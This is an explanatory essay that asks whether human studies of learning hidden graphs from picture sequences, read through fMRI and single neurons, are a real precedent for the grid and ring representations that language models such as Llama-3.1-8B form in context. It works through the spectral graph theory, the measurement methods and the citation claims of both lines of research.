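# Human graph learning and the in-context representations of language models: precedent or analogy?

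## The two experiments and the terms needed to compare them

Graph learning means picking up a network of links from a stream of items without seeing the network itself. Neuroscientists have studied it in people by showing them pictures in an order set by a hidden network, then looking for traces of that network in brain scans. More recently, machine-learning researchers did something similar with large language models and found internal patterns that look a lot like those in the brain scans. Whether the human work is a precedent for the machine work depends on what happened in each experiment and on what "precedent" means.

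In the human experiment, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017, *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*) showed 23 people a sequence of pictures of 12 objects. Each object had a fixed place in a hidden network, and only its neighbours could follow it. The researchers did not tell the participants about the network. For each of about 1,600 pictures, participants pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the object was in its normal or mirrored orientation. The next day, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while showing them seven of the objects in random order. The entorhinal cortex, a region that also helps animals navigate physical space, responded less strongly to an object when the previous object was close to it on the network. The researchers used these responses to draw a map that resembled the network, though no participant reported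 noticing that there was one.

For the model version, described in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a square grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the resulting sequence to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict the next word. Once the sequence was long enough, the grid was visible when they projected the model's internal vectors for the words into two dimensions. They describe the human task as a "visual analog" of their own, with very similar results, and this comparison raises the question of precedent.

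### Graphs, walks and a three-word example

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. For example, the words "lamp", "shoe" and "fish" can form a graph with two edges, one between "lamp" and "shoe" and one between "shoe" and "fish".

A random walk on a graph is a sequence made by moving, at each step, to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. The transition matrix T is the table of probabilities for these steps:

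| From | to lamp | to shoe | to fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| shoe | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| fish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two experiments depart slightly from this definition. Garvert and colleagues required at least three other objects between two showings of the same object, so their walk could never go straight back to the previous object. Park and colleagues used a true walk for their grid, but for a second graph, a ring, they drew random pairs of neighbours. In both cases the graph sets which items are linked, but T alone doesn't determine the exact order in which they appeared.

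Link distance is the smallest number of links between two nodes. It is 1 between "lamp" and "shoe" and 2 between "lamp" and "fish". The seven objects shown in the scanner were one to three links apart.

The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and D is the diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours. For the three words, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

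When each node has a number, multiplying by L gives, for each node, the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. If "lamp" has 5 and the other two have 2, the result is 3 for "lamp", −3 for "shoe" and 0 for "fish", which has the same number as its only neighbour.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, so that the pattern comes out the same as it went in. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The three-word graph has three of them:

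| Eigenvalue | lamp | shoe | fish | Squared differences, summed over the two links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 18 |

Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, gives a way to find the eigenvalues of L without solving equations. When two end nodes are attached to the same middle node, putting 1 on one, −1 on the other and 0 everywhere else always yields an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The constant list always has eigenvalue 0. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal of L, which is 4, so the last one is 3.

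Dividing each entry in the table's final column by the sum of the squares of the three numbers on the nodes (3, 2 and 6) gives the eigenvalue. A low eigenvalue therefore means that linked nodes have similar numbers, which is how University of Washington's *spectral graph theory* describes the low eigenvectors in general. The constant list gives no information about the graph, (1, 0, −1) puts the words in their correct order, and (1, −2, 1) alternates in sign from one neighbour to the next. "Spectral" refers to these eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A spectral embedding draws a graph by using the lowest non-constant eigenvectors as coordinates, and the sum of squared differences is called the Dirichlet energy.

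### Turning vectors and distances into pictures

Both experiments end in a flat map, but the researchers drew the maps by different methods.

Park and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA). If each of 16 words has a vector of several thousand numbers, then each word is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. PCA subtracts the average point and finds the direction along which the words spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the words along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of PCA back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the internal states of a small network as it processed the words of a sentence.

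A principal component gives one number per word, and a Laplacian eigenvector gives one number per node. They are the same kind of object, so researchers can measure how well they match. Subtracting the average also helps, because it removes the uninformative constant pattern.

Garvert and colleagues had a number for each pair of objects rather than vectors, so they used multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of dissimilarities and looks for an arrangement of points whose distances fit it as well as possible. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013) point out in *Examining Similarity Structure* that the usual version of this method leaves the map's position, rotation and reflection arbitrary, so "left" and "up" have no meaning on it. They also note that a perfect fit for n objects may take n − 1 dimensions. A flat map of seven objects therefore usually distorts some of the dissimilarities.

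On the three-word graph the methods agree. The link distances are 1, 1 and 2, and multidimensional scaling reproduces them exactly by putting the words on a line at 1, 0 and −1, which are also the values of the lowest non-constant eigenvector. If the row has a fourth word at the end, the methods disagree. Link distances still give equal gaps, while the eigenvector gives narrower gaps at the ends than in the middle (about 0.54, 0.77 and 0.54). Both maps would look like a row of four words to a casual viewer, so a map that resembles the hidden graph is weaker evidence for a spectral code than it seems.

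### What changes inside a language model as it reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector that depends on which token it is and, in many models, on its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the current position into a probability for every possible next token.

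Attention is the part that moves information from one token's position to another's. An attention head (each layer has several) does this in three steps:

1. It computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position.
2. It forms a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions. The shares in this average depend on how well the tokens match by criteria that the head acquired in training.
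3. It transforms that average and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

When "shoe" comes right after "lamp", an attention head can copy information about "lamp" into the vector for "shoe". A layer's other main component, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately.

The matrices that carry out these steps are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model reads. In-context learning is improvement that comes from the text in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Every "apple" in a prompt begins with the same word vector, but what the layers add to it depends on the words before it, and these additions can come to reflect a grid that appears nowhere in the training data. Structure that forms in this way is an in-context representation. To measure it, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors at a given layer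 over the word's occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. This average is the word's mean token representation.

They scored the predictions separately. If the current word was "shoe", they added the probabilities that the model assigned to "lamp" and "fish", and a perfect model would score 1. Later work uses the same task and score. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies them to grids of nine and sixteen nouns, with a new assignment of words in each of 200 trials.

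*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that the internal vectors fit the hidden layout better as the context grows, but finds that models often can't use those vectors flexibly.

### What the brain scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity loosely and with a delay. According to *Repetition suppression* (Barron, Garvert and Behrens, 2016), a typical 3 mm cube of brain tissue contains more than 100,000 neurons, and the scanner gives one combined reading for all of them. Two objects could therefore excite different neurons in that cube and still produce the same reading.

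fMRI adaptation gets around this by using the fact that neurons respond less to something they have just responded to. Show "lamp" twice in a row and the second response is weaker. If "shoe" comes before "lamp" and excites none of the same neurons, the response to "lamp" stays at full strength. If the two share some neurons, the response drops partway, and the size of the drop indicates the overlap. A weaker response thus means a more similar representation, at least on this reading. For seven objects there are 42 ordered pairs, and Garvert and colleagues showed each pair equally often.

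A response may also be weak because the brain expected the picture. Barron and colleagues describe monkey experiments in which neurons responded more strongly to images that broke a learned order. Similarly, someone who saw "shoe" follow "lamp" many times during training may well expect it to happen again. Barron and colleagues argue that the effects of repetition and expectation are distinct, partly because they occur at different times. In one study of sounds, repetition weakened the signal after 40–60 milliseconds, and expectation did so after 100–200. Presenting the pairs in random order also keeps people from forming new expectations in the scanner, but it may not erase the ones they formed the day before.

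Researchers can read every number in the model's vectors directly, but they have to infer how similarly the brain represents each pair of pictures from how much one picture reduces the response to the next.

### Four meanings of "precedent"

The most modest claim is that neuroscientists used this experimental design first. Nobody disputes the dates, so the claim depends on whether the two designs are the same. In both experiments, researchers randomly assigned arbitrary items to positions on a graph and used the graph to determine the order in which the items appeared. But the human participants judged an object's orientation and never had to predict anything, whereas the model's only task is to predict the next word.

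A bolder claim is that people and models given the same sequence will form internal arrangements of the items with matching geometry. Two maps that both look like the graph aren't enough to test this, because different rules can produce maps that are hard to tell apart by eye, as the row of four words shows.

Someone might instead mean that brains and language models use the same mechanism. Even a perfect match in geometry would leave that open, because geometry alone may not settle which mechanism a model uses. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in language models. One candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests this candidate by making a grid and a ring compete, and reports behaviour that doesn't fit simple copying.

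Finally, "precedent" could be a claim about evidence, namely that the human result gives us a reason to expect spectral features in trained networks. A reader of the 2017 paper could have had good grounds to predict such features in language models, even if the mechanisms differ, provided that brains and models face some common pressure that favours this geometry. But the geometry in models may have a cause that has nothing to do with brains. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the model's representations converge to the low eigenvectors of a Laplacian rescaled by the number and strength of each node's links. If that explains the geometry in models, the human result supports the prediction only to the extent that something similar holds in brains.

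The phrase "trained networks" is also ambiguous, because a trained network can have both features stored in its weights, which remain after the prompt ends, and in-context representations, which depend on the text that produced them. Whatever changed in Garvert and colleagues' participants lasted at least until the next day.

If the analogy were loose, none of these four claims would hold. The results would only look alike, in that a graph appears when researchers plot the data. To tell whether the human findings are more than a loose analogy, we need to compare the two sets of experiments by task, geometry, mechanism, use and lifetime.

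## What people's brains show after random walks on a hidden graph

### A task that gave no reason to learn the graph

Garvert and colleagues showed each participant 12 pictures from a pool of 31, assigned to random positions on the graph, so a pattern shared by the whole group can't come from what the pictures show. They also randomized whether a picture appeared normal or mirrored, so that knowing the graph wouldn't help participants press the right button.

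Participants did a different task in the scanner the next day. They saw each object for one second, and after one picture in ten a green cross prompted them to say whether the last object had carried a small grey patch. They answered correctly 94% of the time, so they were paying attention, and their speed and accuracy didn't depend on where the objects sat on the graph. The researchers used only seven objects, which let them show each ordered pair 30 times to help compensate for the noisy signal. When asked directly afterwards about an underlying structure, participants reported noticing only that some objects were missing on the second day.

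### Distance in the entorhinal cortex

The researchers first searched for places in the brain where the response to an object grew with the number of links between it and the object shown before it. They found one on each side of the brain, in the entorhinal cortex (left p = 0.014, right p = 0.006, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). When they widened the search area to include the hippocampus and some neighbouring cortex, the left side narrowly missed significance. No region elsewhere passed the correction for searching the whole brain. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* does describe a map further forward in the brain, but it emerged only between two scans days apart.

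Searching many places in the brain and reporting the best one makes an effect look larger than it is, so Garvert and colleagues ran two checks. First, they split the distance effect into two independent comparisons, one between neighbours and all other pairs, and one between pairs two links apart and pairs three links apart. They used one comparison to choose the location and the other to test it, then swapped them. Both tests gave p = 0.03. Second, they tested a location taken from an earlier study of how people represent the direction to a goal in physical space. The response there also rose with link distance (p < 0.001), although the step from one link to two wasn't significant on its own.

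The most informative result is that brain responses differed between objects two links apart and objects three links apart. In neither case had the objects directly followed each other during training, so someone who had learned only which pictures can come next should find both equally surprising. The difference rules out this simplest explanation based on expectation, but not every such explanation, because a person could also anticipate what comes two or three pictures later.

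Another possible explanation is that the brain records the delay between objects rather than the links, since objects that are close on the graph also tend to appear close together in the sequence. To test this, the researchers put link distance and the average number of other objects that had come between each pair during training into the same regression. Link distance explained the signal (p = 0.003), but the delay did not do so significantly (p = 0.22). This doesn't rule out an effect of time, but link distance clearly explains some of the signal that the delay doesn't.

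The researchers also tested whether the signal depended on direction. By chance, each participant's walk crossed some links more often one way than the other. The researchers converted these counts into lengths, with frequent steps counted as shorter, and calculated the shortest route between each pair of objects in each direction. They then averaged the two directions to get a second measure. When the two measures were tested together, only the averaged one predicted the response (p = 0.01, versus p = 0.11 for the directional one). Distance on a map has no direction, nor does the graph Laplacian of a network whose links run both ways, whereas a simple record of which object followed which would have one.

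### How good is the recovered map?

To draw the map, the researchers filled a seven-by-seven table with the average response to each object when it followed each of the others. They averaged the two directions for each pair and applied multidimensional scaling. Distances on the map correlated with link distances at r = 0.65 (p = 0.003).

The p-value comes from comparing the true graph with other graphs. The researchers kept the seven points where they were and rewired the seven links in every way that kept the graph connected, which gave 68,295 graphs. Only 0.28% of them matched the points as well as the true graph did. The true links also don't cross on the map, but this is weaker evidence because the same is true of about 13% of the rewired graphs.

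A correlation of 0.65 means that the two sets of distances share about 42% of their variance. That is high for this kind of signal and unlikely to be chance, but it leaves plenty of room for rules other than link distance, especially with only 21 pairs of objects. The only map is also an average of 23 people. Each participant may have had a faint version of the whole map, or different people may have learned different parts that averaging combined.

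### Ruler distance or a sum over future steps

Garvert and colleagues found that a weighted sum of future states fitted their data best. They found no evidence that the brain lays the graph out in Euclidean space, where the distance between two objects is the length of a straight line between them.

Graph theorists call this sum communicability. It counts every walk between two objects, but a two-step walk counts half as much as a one-step walk, a three-step walk a sixth as much, and so on. Two objects with many short walks between them score high, even if they aren't neighbours. Communicability is closely related to the successor representation, which encodes each state by the discounted expected number of future visits to every state. That representation also fitted the brain data.

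Communicability predicted the response in both the left and right entorhinal regions, and on the left it still did when the researchers added Euclidean distance to the same model (p = 0.006). This is decent evidence against a purely Euclidean map. The case against link distance is weaker. Communicability had higher peak statistics (5.5 and 5.8, against 4.4 and 4.8), but the researchers report directly comparing the two measures only in the response times of a separate group, not in the scanner data. The two measures largely agree on a small graph, so the difference in peak statistics is only weak evidence that communicability fits better.

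### Single neurons that learned the neighbours

fMRI adaptation can only suggest that two objects share neurons. Electrodes can test this directly. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded from 17 such patients over 21 sessions. They picked up 1,456 units, each of which is a single neuron or a few that the electrode can't separate. Of these, 546 were in the hippocampus or the entorhinal cortex.

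A day or two before the experiment, each patient looked at about 120 pictures while the researchers noted which ones particular neurons responded to most strongly. They chose six pictures of people and placed them arbitrarily on a graph they call a pyramid. It is a triangle with a node at each corner and at the middle of each side. Each corner links to the two nearest middle nodes, and the three middle nodes link to one another.

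Patients first saw about 120 pictures in random order. They then went through six phases of the same length in which each picture was linked on the graph to the one before it, followed by a final phase in random order. As in Garvert and colleagues' experiment, the task was unrelated to the graph. Patients judged whether the person was male or female, or whether the picture was mirrored. None reported noticing the pattern.

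For example, two neurons in the hippocampus at first responded mainly to a picture of a policeman. Over successive phases, they began to respond more strongly to pictures linked to the policeman than to unlinked ones. Tacikowski and colleagues found 97 neurons of this kind, which made up 16% of the units in the hippocampus and 20% in the entorhinal cortex, both more than expected by chance. The researchers selected these neurons for their behaviour while the pictures followed the graph, so using that behaviour as evidence would be circular. They did not use the final random phase for selection, and in that phase the neurons still responded more to linked pictures than they had at the start (p = 0.018).

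The same neurons also responded less and less to the picture that had originally activated them most. Their activity had spread from that picture to its neighbours on the graph, which is the kind of overlap that Garvert and colleagues had to infer from weaker responses.

The change also appeared when the researchers analyzed all 546 units, not just the selected neurons. They trained a program on the first random phase to guess which picture was on the screen from the activity of these units. In later phases, the program gave less probability to the correct picture and more to the pictures linked to it. The 910 units in other parts of the brain showed no consistent sign of this change.

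### Which geometry the neurons followed

The pyramid is a good graph for telling the three kinds of distance apart because it has four kinds of pair. The last column below gives the weighted sum of walks of up to three steps between two pictures, and a higher number means the pictures are closer.

| Pair of nodes | Link distance | Ruler distance | Weighted sum of walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle nodes | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
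| A corner and a nearby middle node | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A corner and the opposite middle node | 2 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| Two corners | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The pairs in the two lowest rows are both two links apart, but there are two ways to get from a corner to the opposite middle node in two steps and only one way to get from one corner to another. Unlike link distance, the weighted sum depends on the number of routes.

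Tacikowski and colleagues measured how different the neurons' responses were for each pair of pictures and compared these differences with all three kinds of distance. All three fitted better as the patients saw more of the sequence. The weighted sum fitted best, and a drawing of the neural distances from the last three graph-ordered phases looks much like the pyramid with its middle nodes pulled together. The researchers also checked whether familiarity alone might have changed responses to pictures at the middle nodes, which a random walk visits more often because they have more links. They found no significant difference between responses to middle and corner pictures.

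The results are less clear for the period after the order stopped. In the final random phase, the weighted sum still matched the neural distances (p = 0.043), while the other two measures no longer did. However, the weighted sum no longer did significantly better than ruler distance (p = 0.08), and the difference between the first two rows of the table was no longer significant either. So the preference for linked pictures clearly persisted after the ordered sequence ended, but the evidence for the exact geometry comes mostly from the period when pictures were still following the graph. During that period, activity left over from the previous picture could make neighbours look alike, though the researchers reduced this problem by subtracting the activity each neuron showed just before the picture appeared.

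The final phase also came soon after the others, so it can show persistence within a session but not overnight. The entorhinal cortex kept the weighted-sum pattern better than the hippocampus did (p = 0.037). Garvert and colleagues likewise found their effect in the entorhinal cortex a day later, but the two experiments are so different that the agreement is weak evidence.

No two pictures in the pyramid are more than two links apart, so a brain that had learned only which pairs go together would show the same difference between linked and unlinked pictures. The researchers therefore tested five more patients on a diamond-shaped graph with longer routes. Neurons in the hippocampus responded more to pictures two links from the one that drew their strongest response than to pictures three links away, as expected if the response depends on distance.

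### Replay during the breaks

A connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens depending on which neuron fires first, but only if both fire within about 30 milliseconds of each other. The pictures were seconds apart, so this mechanism alone does not explain how the brain could link them.

Tacikowski and colleagues examined neural activity in the breaks between phases, when there were no pictures on the screen. They took sets of three neurons for which the pictures they responded to most strongly formed a path on the graph, and looked at the 30 milliseconds after the first neuron fired. If the brain was running through the path at high speed, the neuron for the second picture should fire before the neuron for the third. The share of such sequences rose over the session (p < 0.001), while the share in the wrong order didn't change significantly.

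In rats, this kind of fast repetition of earlier experience is called replay. It is a plausible way for the brain to turn a slow sequence into lasting connections. The study doesn't show that replay produced the map, because the researchers couldn't block replay and see whether the map still formed.

The 546 hippocampal and entorhinal units also come to only about 26 per session, and each session used different pictures. The recovered pyramid, like Garvert and colleagues' map, therefore combines data from many people. The people with electrodes all had epilepsy, and their doctors chose where to place the electrodes for medical reasons.

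### A pattern shared by different graphs

Both experiments so far concern one graph at a time. A brain might also hold something more general, such as a code for grids that it can reuse when the pictures change. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) looked for such a code.

The researchers trained people on four much larger graphs. Two were hexagonal grids, with 36 and 42 pictures. The other two, with 35 and 42 pictures, were made of groups of seven closely linked pictures, and the groups formed a ring. Participants watched random walks on these graphs over four days. The learning was deliberate, because the researchers told people to make up stories to remember which pictures went together and tested them on it. On the fifth day, participants lay in the scanner and saw runs of three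 linked pictures, with the runs in random order.

Graphs of different sizes have no natural one-to-one match between their nodes, so the researchers couldn't compare them picture by picture. Instead they compared patterns of activity across small patches of the brain:

1. For one graph, they used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in activity.
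2. They took the activity recorded for another graph and measured how much of its variation the same patterns explain.
3. They checked whether the patterns explain more when the two graphs are of the same type.

In the right entorhinal cortex, patterns from hexagonal grids explained activity on hexagonal grids better than patterns from the grouped graphs did (p < 0.01). The same was true in a region the researchers had identified in an earlier study. However, the hexagonal average includes comparisons of each grid with itself in another part of the scan, as well as comparisons between different grids.

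Mark and colleagues found no such effect for the grouped graphs. This is odd, because 26 of the 28 participants could say that those pictures came in groups, while participants could not describe the hexagonal structure. The researchers suggest that their method may be poorly suited to grouped graphs. If the brain codes only whether a picture connects two groups, most runs of three pictures will look alike, leaving little variation to detect. That may be right, but the general claim still rests on one type of graph. The sample is also selected, because the researchers trained two people for each scan and scanned the one who did better.

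Park and colleagues used principal components to draw a single graph in the language-model experiment, whereas Mark and colleagues didn't use them to draw a graph. The equivalent of Mark and colleagues' question for a language model would be whether two grids made of different words spread out along the same directions in the model's vector space. Both grids could be drawn perfectly from the model's representations even if their directions differed.

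### Did people give "very similar results"?

Park and colleagues cite five works for their claim that a visual version of their task has produced very similar results in people. Two are the scanning studies by Garvert and colleagues and by Mark and colleagues (the latter in a 2024 version). The other three are *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020), *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) and *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (Brady, Konkle and Alvarez, 2009).

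| Work | Subject | Random walks on a graph? | Brain measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garvert and colleagues | People | Yes, without quick repeats | fMRI |
| Mark and colleagues (2026) | People | Yes, in training | fMRI |
| Mark and colleagues (2020) | People and models | Yes, and random pairs of neighbours in one condition | None |
| Whittington and colleagues | A computational model | Walks, with the direction of each step given | Comparison with recorded cells |
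| Brady and colleagues | People | No | None |

The last of these has little to do with the claim, because it studies how regularities help memory and involves no graph or sequence. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes a first experiment in which participants saw four circles for one second, each with two colours, and then had to recall one of the colours. Some colours appeared together more often than others, and people remembered those better.

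The 2020 study by Mark and colleagues uses the right kind of sequence, and its condition with random pairs of neighbours resembles the way Park and colleagues presented their ring. But it measured only behaviour, so Park and colleagues are mistaken to cite it, in their closing discussion, among studies in which fMRI showed a structured representation of the graph.

Whittington and colleagues built an artificial network instead of testing people. The network learns to predict the next observation as it moves around a graph, and they compared its internal units with place cells and grid cells, the neurons that animals use to keep track of where they are. Llama's task is also prediction, so in this respect their network is closer to Llama than any of the human experiments are. But we can't learn what happens in people from a resemblance between two artificial networks. Unlike Llama, their network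 also receives as input the kind of step it has just taken, such as "north" or "parent of".

That leaves the two scanning studies, and only Garvert and colleagues recovered a picture of the particular graph that people had seen. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues make a narrower comparison that cites only Garvert and colleagues and Whittington and colleagues, but the latter studied an artificial network. The claim of very similar results in people therefore depends on one experiment with 23 participants and a map of seven objects. Tacikowski and colleagues also recovered a hidden graph from the brain, using the activity of neurons. Park and colleagues don't cite that study, though it would have supported their claim better than most of the papers they list.

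## What happens inside a language model that reads a random walk

### Three graphs and two kinds of sequence

Park and colleagues worked mainly with three graphs: the 4×4 grid of 16 words and 24 links, a ring of 10 words, and a honeycomb of 30 words. The prompt is a random walk for the grid and the honeycomb, but a list of random pairs of neighbours for the ring. Each new pair can start anywhere on the ring, so only about half of the steps in the list follow a link. This makes the ring less similar to the human experiments than the grid.

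The researchers averaged each word's vectors over only the latest 50 tokens, so a word that didn't appear in that window had no vector. A random walk visits a word in proportion to its number of links, so a corner word on the grid comes up about once in 24 steps and a word in the middle about once in 12. A corner word therefore appears only about twice in 50 tokens on average, and sometimes not at all. To get a vector for every word, the researchers used as many prompts as there were words, each starting at a different place on the same graph. The picture therefore combines the model's readings of several prompts, somewhat as the human maps combine several people. This matters less for the model, because its weights are identical each time.

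### What the accuracy score rewards

The model's score at each step is the total probability that it gives to valid next words. Suppose the walk is at "apple", in a corner of the grid, and the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "sand". Here are three possible predictions:

| Prediction | bird | sand | Other grid words | All other words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours equally | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
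| One neighbour only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Any of the other 15 grid words | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |

The top two rows get the same score, even though only the first matches the transition matrix, which gives each neighbour a probability of ½. A high score therefore means that the model's predictions follow the links, but not that its probabilities are right.

The last row shows the score a model could achieve if it knew which words were in the grid but nothing about the links between them. This score would be higher in the middle of the grid, where words have four neighbours, and would average about 0.21 over a long walk. So 0.21 is a more sensible baseline for the results than zero.

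### The grid takes shape

Llama scores well above that. In an independent reproduction, ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports a score of about 0.90 on the 4×4 grid after roughly 1,000 tokens. The grid also appeared in the plot of the internal vectors, even though they were averaged over the last 200 positions instead of the last 50, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact window.

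Park and colleagues made their main plot from the vectors after layer 26 of the model's 32. As they lengthened the prompt, the points for the 16 words moved into a grid, with linked words side by side. The grid is clearest in the deeper layers. In earlier layers, the arrangement still partly reflects the words' usual meanings. On the ring, for example, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By layer 26 they are on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them, and the separation is clearer with a longer prompt.

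The grid is wide in the middle and squeezed at the edges. Park and colleagues think this is because the walk visits the four middle words more often. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* argues that attention is a more basic cause, because it gives more weight to words that occur more often. On this account, the model effectively works with a different graph, in which links between frequent words are stronger than links at the edge. Some squeezing would occur even without either effect, because the lowest non-constant eigenvectors of a 4×4 grid narrow the gaps at the ends of each side, as in the row of four words.

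### Energy falls before accuracy climbs

People may see a grid in a plot even when there isn't one, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy. For whole vectors, this is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of linked words, so it falls as those vectors become more alike.

Giving every word the same vector would trivially reduce the energy to zero. Llama's energy never reached zero and the words stayed apart in the plots, so the model didn't do this. The researchers also recalculated the energy after centring the vectors and scaling them to a standard spread, so that bunching the words together would no longer lower it. The curves looked similar but noisier, especially for the rings.

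On all three graphs, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure correctly before it can make valid predictions. The timing fits that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the model predicts well because of the structure. A single process could lower the energy and raise the accuracy, with the energy changing first.

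The energy also doesn't always fall as the picture becomes clearer. *Belief or Circuitry?* gave the same model a walk on a ring of 16 words. The ring was only partly visible after 200 tokens and clear after 1,400. The energy, divided in this study by the overall spread of the vectors, rose from 0.785 in a short prompt to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. Vectors with no relation to the ring would give about 1.07, so linked words were more alike than expected by chance in both cases. The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, but the energy account predicts a fall as the ring emerges. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the energy adds up differences over all 4,096 dimensions of the vectors, whereas the picture shows only two.

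### A bend in the curve, and the percolation idea

When Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against prompt length on a logarithmic scale, it rose slowly at first and then much faster. A model that only remembered which words had already appeared would produce a curve of a different shape on the ring of 50 words and the grid of 25 words that they tested. They fitted two straight lines to each measured curve and took the point where the lines meet as the transition.

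The prompt length needed to reach this point grows as a power law with the size of the graph, so doubling the side of a grid multiplies that length by the same factor whatever the starting size. The same pattern held for honeycombs.

Park and colleagues suggest that percolation may explain the bend. Percolation theory describes how a network becomes connected as it gains links in random order. At first the nodes form only small, separate clusters. Past a certain number of links, a large share of the nodes quickly join into one cluster.

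The connection to the model's vectors goes through the energy:

1. Suppose that the links the model has picked up so far leave the words in separate clusters.
2. Giving every word in a cluster the same number then costs no energy, because no link runs between clusters.
3. The patterns with the lowest energy therefore show which cluster each word belongs to, but nothing about how the words are arranged inside it.
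4. When the clusters join, these uninformative patterns disappear, and the lowest patterns that remain show the layout of the graph.

If the model minimizes energy, the grid should therefore become visible at about the moment when the clusters join.

The researchers call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which blurs any sharp transition, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

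The percolation idea has a more basic problem on the grid. A random walk never jumps, so the links it has crossed always form one connected piece, and there are no separate clusters to join. Percolation fits the ring better, because the pairs there arrive in random order. But any two missing links cut a ring in two, so a large cluster forms only when almost every link is present, and there is no sudden transition halfway. Percolation could still apply to the grid if a link has no effect until the model has seen it several times, since the links past that threshold might be scattered. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a power law alone isn't good evidence of percolation, because many processes produce one.

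### Words that already have an order

"Apple" and "sand" have no natural order, so there is little to compete with the grid. The days of the week do have an order, and earlier work had found that language models arrange them in a circle, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring, in which linked days aren't neighbours in the real week, and gave the model random pairs from this ring.

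The first two principal components showed the days in their ordinary weekly circle. Someone who looked only at the usual two-dimensional plot would have seen the new links crossing that circle in a star shape, and might have concluded that the model had learned nothing. The new ring was in the third and fourth components. The energy also fell only in those two, while the ordinary circle stayed as it was.

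The model's predictions changed more completely than the plot of its vectors did. With very little context, the model predicted days according to the real week. This tendency weakened quickly at first and then more slowly as the prompt continued, and the model came to predict mostly according to the new ring. So the structure that accounts for most of the variation in the vectors isn't necessarily the one that best matches the model's predictions.

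This result also limits an explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. The paper proposes that ordinary meaning fades because it consists largely of patterns that differ sharply between linked words, and the model's layers gradually remove such patterns. The circle of the real week is such a pattern because it puts linked days far apart, yet it was still the largest pattern at layer 21, the layer plotted. The weekday result doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the limit of very long prompts and very many layers, but real models can evidently stop well short of that limit.

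Two new structures can also coexist. *Belief or Circuitry?* placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then built prompts from 100-token stretches of walks on one or the other. When a prompt mixed the two equally, both layouts were visible in the vectors, each in its own set of principal components. This separation is informative, but the right angles between the two sets, which the study emphasizes, are not, because principal components are always at right angles.

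Garvert and colleagues placed their objects at random, and nobody in that experiment had to learn an order that clashed with one they already knew. The human studies that Park and colleagues' comparison relies on therefore include no counterpart to the weekday result.

### The same picture in other models

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more models: Llama-3.2-1B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They found similar maps in all four, and again the energy reached its minimum before the accuracy rose.

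The rings were harder to find, however. The researchers took the grids and honeycombs from each model's last layer but the rings from layers 14, 10, 16 and 20. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring was in the second and third components instead of the first and second. Trying many layers and components makes it easier to find a ring by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain results this consistent, but the need to search does mean that the ring isn't the largest pattern everywhere in the model.

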